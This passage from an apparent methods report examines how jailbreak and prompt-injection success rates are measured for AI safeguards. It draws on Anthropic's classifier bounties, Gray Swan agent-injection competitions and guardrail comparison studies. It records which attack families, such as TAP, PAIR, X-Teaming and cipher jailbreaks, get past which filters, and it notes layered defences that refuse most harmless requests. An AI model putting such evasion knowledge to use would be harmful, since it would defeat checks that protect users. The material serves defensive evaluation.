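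To find out what persistent people could do, Anthropic invited 405 testers to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Here that meant one method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype was not the system behind the 4.4%, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for practical use.

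The testers sent in 113 reports, nine of which answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues also combined each person's reports, because a real attacker can use several methods. The best tester answered six questions with about as much detail as the unprotected model gave. At the half-detail standard, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so an average over the questions would depend on which ones Anthropic had chosen.

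Anthropic described 183 of the testers as "active", meaning they had made at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks by the classifiers. The second condition depends on how well the defence works. A tester who quickly found a way through, and so was blocked fewer than three times, would not count as active. This probably made little difference with such a strict prototype, but with a more lenient filter it could remove the most successful attackers from the count.

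There could also be a small risk even though none of the 183 people succeeded. If each had a 1.6% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them did.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended after five days, it would have recorded nobody getting through all eight questions.

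13,960 people tried the demo. Anthropic based its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one question, to measure how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience.

| Result | Participants | Share of the 339 | Share of all 13,960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared all eight questions | 4 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Used a universal jailbreak | 1 | 0.3% | 0.007% |

The demo's result is compatible with the invited testers' result. If each of the 183 testers had had a 1 in 339 chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would have been 58%. The two tests also used different systems, questions and attackers.

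Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier than real misuse. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. Both reasons are sound, but they apply to finding a jailbreak. Once someone has found and shared a universal jailbreak, others can use it without a grader until the developer blocks it.

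*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version. A low-compute probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that reads the request and answer together. The paper's main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found one in about 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. They had found 13 in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand, against a system of the earlier design.

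This rate divides the number of attack methods by the number of queries, including all those a tester used to develop a method, so it does not mean that the new system stopped 99.9995% of attacks. The count of methods also leaves out an attack that got five questions answered.

The improvement is also less certain than it appears from the two rates. At the older rate, testers would have been expected to find three or four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If discoveries are independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none without any improvement. Between the two campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria, and raised the rewards for universal attacks. Cunningham and colleagues count only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using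 the programme for something else. But a stricter filter puts more users above 5%, which adds their queries to the denominator and lowers the rate.

A result of zero depends on who was attacking. No tester found an attack that got the new version to answer all eight questions at half the usual detail. Testers in the bounty programme for an intermediate version also found none, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

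Details of this kind can disappear when a company summarises old results. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that one universal jailbreak was found in a bug bounty programme for the first generation. According to the company's 2025 account, the invited testers had found none, and the successful jailbreak came from the public demo. The demo did offer prizes, but a reader could easily credit the jailbreak to the invited testers instead.

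### Which figure a deployer needs

Which rate matters depends on how successful attacks cause harm. If a company's agents read a large volume of email, each success may cause a separate and limited loss, so the company needs the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt. If its agents receive 10,000 injections, each sent once, and the ASR per attempt is 0.5%, it should expect about 50 successes. It also needs the false positive rate to know how often the defence flags harmless email.

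A company that expects a determined attacker to target one database should ask for the ASR per goal, measured at the number of attempts the attacker could make before anyone intervened. Limiting repeated attempts, which lowers *K* in the formula, may then help as much as a better filter, which lowers *p*.

An attacker who wants to build a weapon may need answers to a series of questions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time. But a universal jailbreak makes the chances far from independent, because a method that works for one question will probably work for the others. The developer then needs to know whether anyone can find such a method and how much work it takes.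 The tester who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the 2026 system reported spending 30 hours on it. That figure is more useful for judging a determined attacker's chances than a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries.

### The injection competition of 2026

The same questions of counting apply to indirect prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants tried to use these injections to make agents running on 13 models carry out a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about an important deadline as read. Gray Swan asked for any additional filters to be switched off, so the results describe the models and not complete products.

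Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The attack success rate is therefore 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. They use the rate per chat, which matches the usual meaning of an attempt. Unsubmitted chats count as failures, so the 3.2% is too low if participants overlooked some successes. The 12.8% partly reflects how well participants chose what to submit.

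In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final answer met further criteria, which always included hiding the attack from the user. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its ASR was 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also passed the second judge. In most scenarios, the competition would have recorded a failed attack if an agent leaked a file and then told the user.

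The gap between attempts and goals was widest for the most resistant model. The results below leave out four pilot scenarios.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| ASR per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Participants made an average of about 324 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.5. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the formula would predict at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 35%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, as in the example of defence B, although participants also spread their attempts unevenly.

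Participants differed even more in how active they were. The 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the chats, submissions and successes, so the ASR mostly measures what a small group achieved with the models and scenarios it preferred. For the scenarios in which agents used tools such as email or shopping services, Dziemian and colleagues give an ASR of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that it appears to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent, although many came from the same people using similar attacks. The uneven effort probably does not explain the ranking of the models, since most faced between 130 and 160 different participants, and the models that more people attacked did not have clearly higher rates.

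Successes accumulated at a nearly constant pace for every model. Participants were still succeeding when the competition ended, so more time would probably have brought more successes. For some models, the pace increased between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found a widely effective method and reused it. A steady pace keeps the rate per attempt stable, but the share of scenarios with at least one success can only rise as attempts continue. Anyone who records that share should therefore also record the number of attempts.

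A system's record may leave out attempts that an attacker made on other systems before breaking it. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop a method on one model, failing hundreds of times, and then have a good chance of breaking another model on the first attempt.

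Many attacks that had succeeded against a model also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the repeated attacks worked. These failures offer a defender little protection, because an attacker can retry. If an injection works half the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it three times has an 88% chance of at least one success.

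### The agent competition of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier and larger Gray Swan competition. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. That is about 3.4%, but the paper gives an overall ASR of 12.7%. It defines the ASR as successes divided by user sessions, and a session can contain several messages, which probably explains the difference. If the 12.7% covers all sessions, there were about 490,000, with an average of between three and four attempts in each. The rate counted over goals was 100%, because participants broke every model in every scenario.

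The two competitions had similar rates per attempt, 3.4% and 3.2%. Their other rates, 12.7% and 12.8%, match only by coincidence, because one is a share of sessions and the other a share of submissions. The attacks differed too. In 2025, participants could also attack an agent directly by chatting with it, which succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect injections. They generally did not have to hide the attack from a user, and they could appeal to human experts if an automated judge ruled against them.

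It would be just as misleading to conclude from the 27.1% for indirect injections in 2025 and the 3.2% in 2026 that agents had become eight times safer, because the units differ and the later competition set a harder task. In 2025 every model failed in every scenario, while a year later Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of 37. These results per goal look like better evidence of progress, but the 2025 models faced about 82,000 attempts each on average, nearly seven times as many as Opus 4.5.

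Zou and colleagues also report results at fixed numbers of attempts, using a selected set of successful attacks. With one query per scenario, these attacks broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, they broke nearly all the scenarios for most models. Because the attacks were selected for having already worked, these percentages overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve with the same number of queries. However, a later test that used the same attacks and number of queries could be compared with them directly.

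## Recording a rate for one defence and for several used together

Testers usually record their results in a table with attacks along one side and defences along the other. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) published a large one in *JailbreakRadar*. They put 160 forbidden questions to nine models, using 16 attacks, with and without eight added defences. The table below shows some of their attack success rates (ASRs). Its last row averages all 16 attacks.

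| Attack | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| COLD | 45% | 45% | 39% | 25% | 17% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| Average of 16 | 51% | 47% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

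The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that Meta trained on a large collection of attacks. Llama Guard 3 is a larger Meta model that checks requests and answers for harmful content.

Prompt Guard stopped LAA, the strongest attack, completely. Like several of the other attacks, LAA starts from human-written prompt templates, and Chu and colleagues suggest that the resulting prompts are similar enough to be easy to recognise. TAP and PAIR, which keep rewriting the request, produce more varied prompts, and Prompt Guard lowered TAP's success rate only from 65% to 59%. Chu and colleagues single out PAIR and TAP as attacks whose success rates stayed above 15% with all eight defences switched on, but their table shows that those of DrAttack and COLD did too.

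### What an average leaves out

Prompt Guard and Llama Guard 3 have nearly the same average in the last row, but they perform differently against individual attacks. Prompt Guard's ASRs range from 0% to 59%, and Llama Guard 3's from 3% to 41%. Against TAP, Prompt Guard has an interception rate of about 9%, compared with about 42% for Llama Guard 3.

The average also depends on which attacks the testers included. Seven of the 16 attacks use or start from jailbreak prompts that people had written. Without those seven, the average ASR is 36% for Prompt Guard and 23% for Llama Guard 3, so anyone choosing between the two by their record would pick Llama Guard 3.

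Each cell in the table is an average over models, which can hide large differences between them. AIM, a jailbreak prompt that circulated online, has an average of 62%, but it succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3 and on none with Llama 3.

A guardrail with a low average attack success rate (ASR) can still give no protection against a particular attack. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against nine attacks. The lowest average ASR, 13.5%, was for a version of GuardReasoner that reasons about each request before the model sees it. Against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, the ASR with this guardrail was 92%, compared with 91% without any guardrail. Its average over the other eight attacks was below 4%.

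Wang and colleagues also combined five measures into one score: ASR, delay, memory use, false positives and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. Prompt Guard came first because it is fast and small, although it let about 60% of the attacks through. The version of GuardReasoner with the lowest ASR came last. This ranking is useful only to a buyer who weights the five measures equally.

### What a reusable record contains

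Two careful studies can report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model. Chu and colleagues found that AutoDAN, an automated attack, succeeded on 52% of questions against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no added defence. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 2%, also with no added defence, even though they allowed the attack more rounds of search.

The questions and the judge probably account for much of the difference. Llama 3 answered 39% of Chu and colleagues' questions without any attack, because their set includes topics such as political campaigning that models often treat as harmless. Wang and colleagues used a different set and counted an answer as a success only if the judge gave it the highest of five scores. A stored rate therefore needs at least the following details:

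- The model and its version. Prompt Guard passed about 60% of the attacks on both models that Wang and colleagues tested, but the ASR was 16% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 34% on Vicuna-13B, which refuses less by itself.
- The defence and its version. Against LAA, the ASR was 50% with the original Llama Guard, 51% with its second version and 10% with its third.
- The threshold. Chu and colleagues set their perplexity filter slightly above the highest value among the plain forbidden questions, so it could not block any of those questions in their original form. A stricter setting would have stopped more attacks and more harmless requests.
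- The false positive rate, with the harmless requests used to measure it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, no guardrail blocked more than 8.3% of ordinary instructions, but one blocked 22.1% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
- The attack family, since the same filter can stop one family and miss another, as Prompt Guard did with LAA and TAP.
- The attacker's knowledge and budget. Wang and colleagues' table combines fixed prompts, prompts tailored to the model, and attacks that adjust to the responses of the guarded system. Only the last kind gives each guardrail its own set of prompts. The number of attempts matters for the reasons given in the previous section.
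- The judge and the questions. Chu and colleagues compared three scoring methods with human labels on 640 answers. Their own judge, which gives three separate verdicts on each answer, agreed with people in 94.8% of cases, a keyword rule in 75.6% and a model giving a single verdict in 67.0%.
- The date. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. In February the name "GPT-3.5" began to refer to a newer version, and every attack except PAIR became less successful. Small changes continued afterwards, although the version number stayed the same.

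The record also needs the ASR without the defence so that readers can calculate an interception rate. Chu and colleagues give this figure for every attack but do not measure false positives, so their table does not show how many harmless requests the eight defences would block together.

### Layers that see different attacks

When a system has several layers of defence, a later layer usually receives only the attacks that earlier layers let through, so its interception rate is measured only on those attacks.

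*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with two layers. An input agent compares each request with stored jailbreak prompts and with summaries of published attack methods. If it finds nothing, the model answers, and an output agent compares the answer with stored examples of harmful ones. Of all the attack prompts for the model ChatGLM3-6B, the input agent detected 93.1%, and the two agents together detected 93.9%.

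These figures include prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Chang and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only prompts that the model had answered harmfully, so the overall rate in that test is close to an interception rate.

| Defence | Missed at input | Caught at output, as a share of those missed | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
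| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |
| AutoDefense (output only) | – | 47.3% | 47.3% |

GuardrailAgent's input agent missed 13.7% of the prompts, and its output agent missed 84.1% of those, so 11.5% got through both. That is nearly twice the 6.1% that went undetected in the first test.

AutoDefense and GuardrailAgent's output agent were tested on different sets of attacks, so the threefold difference in their rates does not mean that AutoDefense checks answers three times as well. AutoDefense was tested on every attack, including the easy ones, while the output agent was tested only on those that had already got past the input agent. Chang and colleagues point out this difference themselves. A fair comparison would run both on the same answers.

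A layer's conditional rate can also change without any change to the layer. If GuardrailAgent's output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system adds the prompt to the input agent's store. The input agent should then stop similar prompts, leaving the output agent with the attacks that neither had recognised. The output agent's recorded rate could fall as a result.

The calculation is different if the second layer checks only what the first has flagged, as in Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers, because an attack then gets through if either layer misses it.

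### The formula for two layers

Suppose an attack has to get past two layers that both receive the same inputs. Let *p*₁ be the share of attacks that would get past the first layer and *p*₂ the share that would get past the second. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past both is *p*₁*p*₂, so two layers that each let through 10% would together let through 1%.

Usually they do not fail independently. For each attack, write 1 if it gets past a layer and 0 if it does not. The covariance of these two variables is the share of attacks that get past both layers, minus *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives:

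share past both layers = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each layer alone lets through 10% of attacks, the two together let through 1% + ρ × 9%. With ρ = 0.6, that is 6.4%, more than six times the 1% that would get through if the layers failed independently. The second layer then stops only 36% of the attacks that reach it, although it stops 90% when tested alone. With ρ = 1, it stops none of the attacks that reach it.

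Layers can have correlated failures even if they share no code or training data. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee in software reliability research that independently developed programs will fail together if some cases are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard to detect, and each of two filters misses half of those at random and none of the others. Each filter misses 10% of all attacks. Together they miss a quarter of the hard ones, or 5% of the total, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. The same paper cites evidence that models from different vendors agree on most of the cases that both get wrong, so buying the filters from different companies may not help much.

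Results from Chu and colleagues show how inaccurate it can be to assume that defences are independent. Seven of the eight defences are filters, and Chu and colleagues report the share of prompts that passed each filter and the share that passed the whole set.

| Attack | Past all filters if independent | Past all filters, measured |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5% | 19% |
| TAP | 8% | 23% |
| COLD | 13% | 29% |
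| DrAttack | 42% | 55% |

The middle column multiplies the seven separate rates. Because those rates are averages over several models, some of the gap may come from differences between models. Even so, a developer who had multiplied the rates for PAIR would have expected only about a quarter as many prompts to get through as actually did.

### Seven safeguards tested separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, argue that people who combine defences often confuse three quantities:

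- Co-vulnerability is the extent to which the same harmful requests succeed against two defences when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each.
- Co-failure is the extent to which two defences fail on the same prompt. The formula above needs this quantity.
- The residual ASR is what an attacker achieves against the complete system.

These measures are not interchangeable. For example, two filters might each be beatable on every request, but only by prompts that the other filter would catch. Co-vulnerability would then be 100% and co-failure 0%.

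Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three with seven safeguards around the small open model Vicuna-7B. One filter looks for improbable text and another for unusual tokens (the units in which a model reads text). Two probes read the model's internal activity, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. A guard model classifies requests and answers. A priming prompt encourages the model to refuse, and an aggregator makes several slightly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority of the responses.

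The attacker knew which safeguard it faced. In the main experiment, it used a genetic search, which repeatedly varies prompts and selects among them. A second attack used a language model that rewrote its prompt after reading the target's reply. The tests covered 100 harmful requests, with three runs of each attack.

| Safeguard | ASR, genetic search | ASR, rewriting attack | Harmless requests refused |
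|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

#### The baseline correlation

Under the genetic search, the co-vulnerability correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. To check whether this showed that the safeguards share weaknesses, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against the model with no safeguard. The results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.620 with one another. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, which is less than the spread of up to 0.094 among the three correlations averaged to produce it.

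Most of the correlation arises because some requests are easier than others to get answered. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for difficulty, the average correlation between these safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Because of this drop, the researchers could not identify any pair as a particularly bad combination from the experiment, although the safeguards are still not independent.

The pairs that include the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110. These low values do not show that the defences have the diversity a developer would want, because two defences with very different failure rates cannot have a high correlation. If one lets through 3% of attacks and the other 73%, the maximum is about 0.11, even if every attack that beats the stronger defence also beats the weaker one.

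#### Safeguards that change nothing

To measure co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on whatever the model answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always testing the undefended model as well, to identify defences that are doing nothing.

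Before the attacks, the middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93, meaning it gave a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form. After the genetic search reworked them, it blocked none of 300. The attack pushed every score well below the threshold, into the range of harmless requests.

A high block rate can be just as misleading. On a second model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same kind of probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the attacks succeeded on almost the same prompts with the probe as without it.

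#### The complete system

Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together had a residual ASR of 57%. Multiplying their separate ASRs would have predicted 14%. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a better estimate, the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against each of the six in separate tests. This accounts for the correlations, but at 47% it was still too low. For four pairs of safeguards, the same method gave estimates 7 to 9 percentage points too low, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

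Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. If two safeguards did nothing, separate runs of the attack would each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. By the formula, both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests, but the ASR of the combined system would still be 74%. This gap of seven points is about as large as those for the real pairs, and it arises only because the attack does not succeed on the same requests every time. Whatever the cause, calculating the combined ASR from separate results made the system look safer than it was.

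Interaction between the safeguards is a more convincing explanation for the refusals. Out of 100 harmless requests, 60 drew a refusal from at least one of the seven safeguards when each ran alone, but the complete system refused 83. This test involved no search for attacks, and the result was the same in all three runs. The system also refused 398 of 400 requests in a second set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

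The complete system, including the guard model, had an attack success rate of about 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The six additional safeguards therefore added no measurable protection against this attack, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 26% to 83%.

#### A different attack

The rewriting attack reversed the ranking. The guard model's ASR rose from 3% to 19%, while the priming prompt, which had been useless against the genetic search, had the lowest ASR at 7%. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of attempts failed against the guard model, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard's interception rate dropped from about 96% to about 13%. Both interception rates are approximate because the attacker searched separately with and without the guard and so used different prompts.

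The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the rewriting attack only 24. This difference may be why the rewriting attack did worse against most of the safeguards, but it cannot explain why that attack did better against the guard model.

Judge error does not explain the rise from 3% to 19% either. Two checks of the same answer by the judge gave different verdicts 4.7% of the time, which is far too little to account for it. This inconsistency matters more for the small differences among the weaker safeguards.

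Both target models are small and several years old, and the study covers only single-message jailbreaks, so its correlations and error rates may not apply to current commercial systems. The method also becomes less informative as defences improve, because it needs attacks that succeed. None of 300 attempts succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat with all seven safeguards. That result is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 1%, but it provides no joint failures for estimating a correlation.

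## Which attacks the rate was measured on

The limit of about 1% from 300 failed attempts holds only if those attempts are independent random draws from the attacks the defence will face. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their attack three times on each of 100 requests. If the three runs on a request always ended the same way, the 300 attempts would give no more information than 100 independent ones, and the limit would be about 3%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the testers did not try.

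### No list to draw from

Testers use the attacks they can find, because anyone can invent a new attack and there is no full list to sample from at random, as a pollster can from an electoral register. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can serve as an existence proof, and a single successful attack proves that a system can fail, however the tester found it. Attacks gathered this way are not enough to establish a rate, because a rate depends on how often each kind of attack appears in the sample.

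*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences on six open models. Most of the tests used 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic papers. These sources may offer less variety than expected, because people copy prompts from one site to another. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) combined two public collections and found that some prompts in one were based on prompts in the other.

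Developers can also train their models on public attacks. Without any added defence, four of the six models tested by Pratap and colleagues refused all 100 prompts. Defences had no successful attacks to intercept on those models, so the test could only show whether a defence made attacks more successful. With four of the defences, the attack success rate (ASR) of at least one of these models rose above 0%. The largest rise was to 11%, on DeepSeek-R1.

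Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of shared wording, the requests in the two sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The lower similarity to real queries is unsurprising, since most users are not attackers. The useful comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

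### Attacks chosen because they had worked

Most attempts fail, so people who build test sets often keep only attacks that have already succeeded against some model. Dziemian and colleagues chose the 2,679 attacks that they reran after their competition this way. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 2.5% on this set, compared with 0.5% in the competition.

The set is still easier for Opus 4.5 than one aimed at it would be, because only 44 of the attacks had originally beaten that model. At least half of those 44 worked again, so they accounted for at least 22 of Opus 4.5's roughly 67 failures, despite making up less than 2% of the set. The set contains no such attacks for a model that took no part in the competition. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added afterwards, had an attack success rate of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may well be safer, but participants had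 searched for weaknesses only in the older one.

Quotas further change the mix of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. For the 2025 competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a limit of five, which reduced about 62,000 successes to 4,700. A scenario that participants broke thousands of times therefore contributes no more attacks per model than one they broke five times. This gives a test good coverage, but the proportions of attacks in it no longer reflect what people tried.

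How attacks are chosen can matter as much as which attacks are available. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes building test sets from prompts that had worked on several development models. The most effective selection method produced a set that was 81.8% effective, compared with 53.1% for a baseline method.

A collection of attacks can also consist mostly of one technique. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects 28 jailbreaks from bug bounties, government testers and published papers, and 19 of them use ciphers. A defence that recognised only ciphers could stop 68% of them.

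The choice of attacks can make the same model look safe or unsafe. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on two older test sets, but 32% on attacks that people had written for an email competition described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). The tasks also differed, so the choice of attacks may not explain the whole gap.

### Attacks missing from the logs

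A system in public use receives attacks in the proportions in which people actually send them, but its log misses successful attacks that nobody notices. Blocked attacks are logged automatically, so an interception rate calculated from the log can be too high.

If a filter blocks 970 attacks in a month and the company discovers ten that got through, the interception rate calculated from its log is 99%. If another 90 got through unnoticed, the true rate is 91%. A gap like this between the logged and true rates is likely, because attackers often try to avoid notice.

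*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated evaluator with human labels and found that the evaluator missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall, 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. A company that relied on such an evaluator would undercount successful jailbreaks most in biology, and might conclude that its defence worked best there.

The attacks that a detector misses may be as dangerous as those it catches. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, between 39% and 44% of the attacks missed by two production detectors succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught. In the email competition, however, only about 7,200 of 180,000 undetected attacks (4%) got the agent to call its email tool, compared with 34,000 of 183,000 detected ones (19%). Participants evidently found it hard to write attacks that both escaped detection and controlled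 the agent. Because the two results differ, an operator cannot infer how much harm missed attacks do from the strength of the detected attacks in its log.

Two reviewers can estimate how many attacks are missing by searching the same traffic independently. If one finds 40 successful attacks, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. The two lists together contain 50, so both reviewers missed an estimated 10. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) notes that software engineers borrowed this capture–recapture method from ecology to estimate how many defects remain in a program. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same well-hidden attacks.

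### How much a family of attacks counts for

Even a well-chosen sample provides less information than its size suggests if many of the attacks are variations on one method. The largest group of near-identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found consisted of 63 attacks written by one participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. For *n* attacks in families of *m*, the effective sample size is:

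effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of attacks in the same family. It is 0 if belonging to the same family makes no difference and 1 if all attacks in a family succeed or fail together. The divisor is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the measured rate.

If a test uses 1,000 attacks in 20 families of 50, and the correlation within families is ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 attacks then count as about 64 independent ones, and the confidence interval is about four times (√15.7) as wide as it would be if all 1,000 were independent. Adding another 50 variants to each family would raise the effective number only from 64 to 65, while doubling the number of families would raise it to 127.

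Correlations can be much higher than 0.3. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of AI advice on industrial maintenance, has many questions based on each of a set of rules. Within a rule, ρ averaged about 0.9 across 30 models. With about 45 questions per rule, the design effect was about 40, so the whole test gave only about as much information as 130 independent questions. When each rule was treated as one observation, no comparison between the closest leading models was statistically significant. Attack families may be more or less uniform than these rules.

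Repeating one item adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten judgements of the same item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements. A tester who reruns an attack ten times learns how reliably it works, but little about other attacks.

#### Where to draw the line between families

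The formula requires a list of attack families, and there is no standard way to produce one. *LLMail-Inject* used one program to divide its attacks into 500 groups and a second that found 198 groups and left 92,615 attacks ungrouped. The paper also lists 12 broad techniques derived from successful attacks in the second phase. These divisions would give different effective sample sizes. The paper recommends keeping each team's attacks together when splitting the data for training and testing, because near-duplicates would otherwise end up in both sets.

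An attack can belong to one family by the request it was made from and to another by the method it uses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry consortium's test in which 11 attack methods each transform the same 264 harmful requests. Each type of harm has only 24 requests, so the result for one type rests on 264 attack prompts (24 × 11) that are not independent. If results for versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.3, those 264 prompts would give as much information as 66 independent ones. Results are also dependent because the same 11 methods are used on every request.

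The consortium withheld each system's results for individual types of harm because it could not give reliable margins of error. Maple, Yucel and colleagues cite the small number of requests and the automated judge's error rate as reasons.

#### Studies that ignore the families

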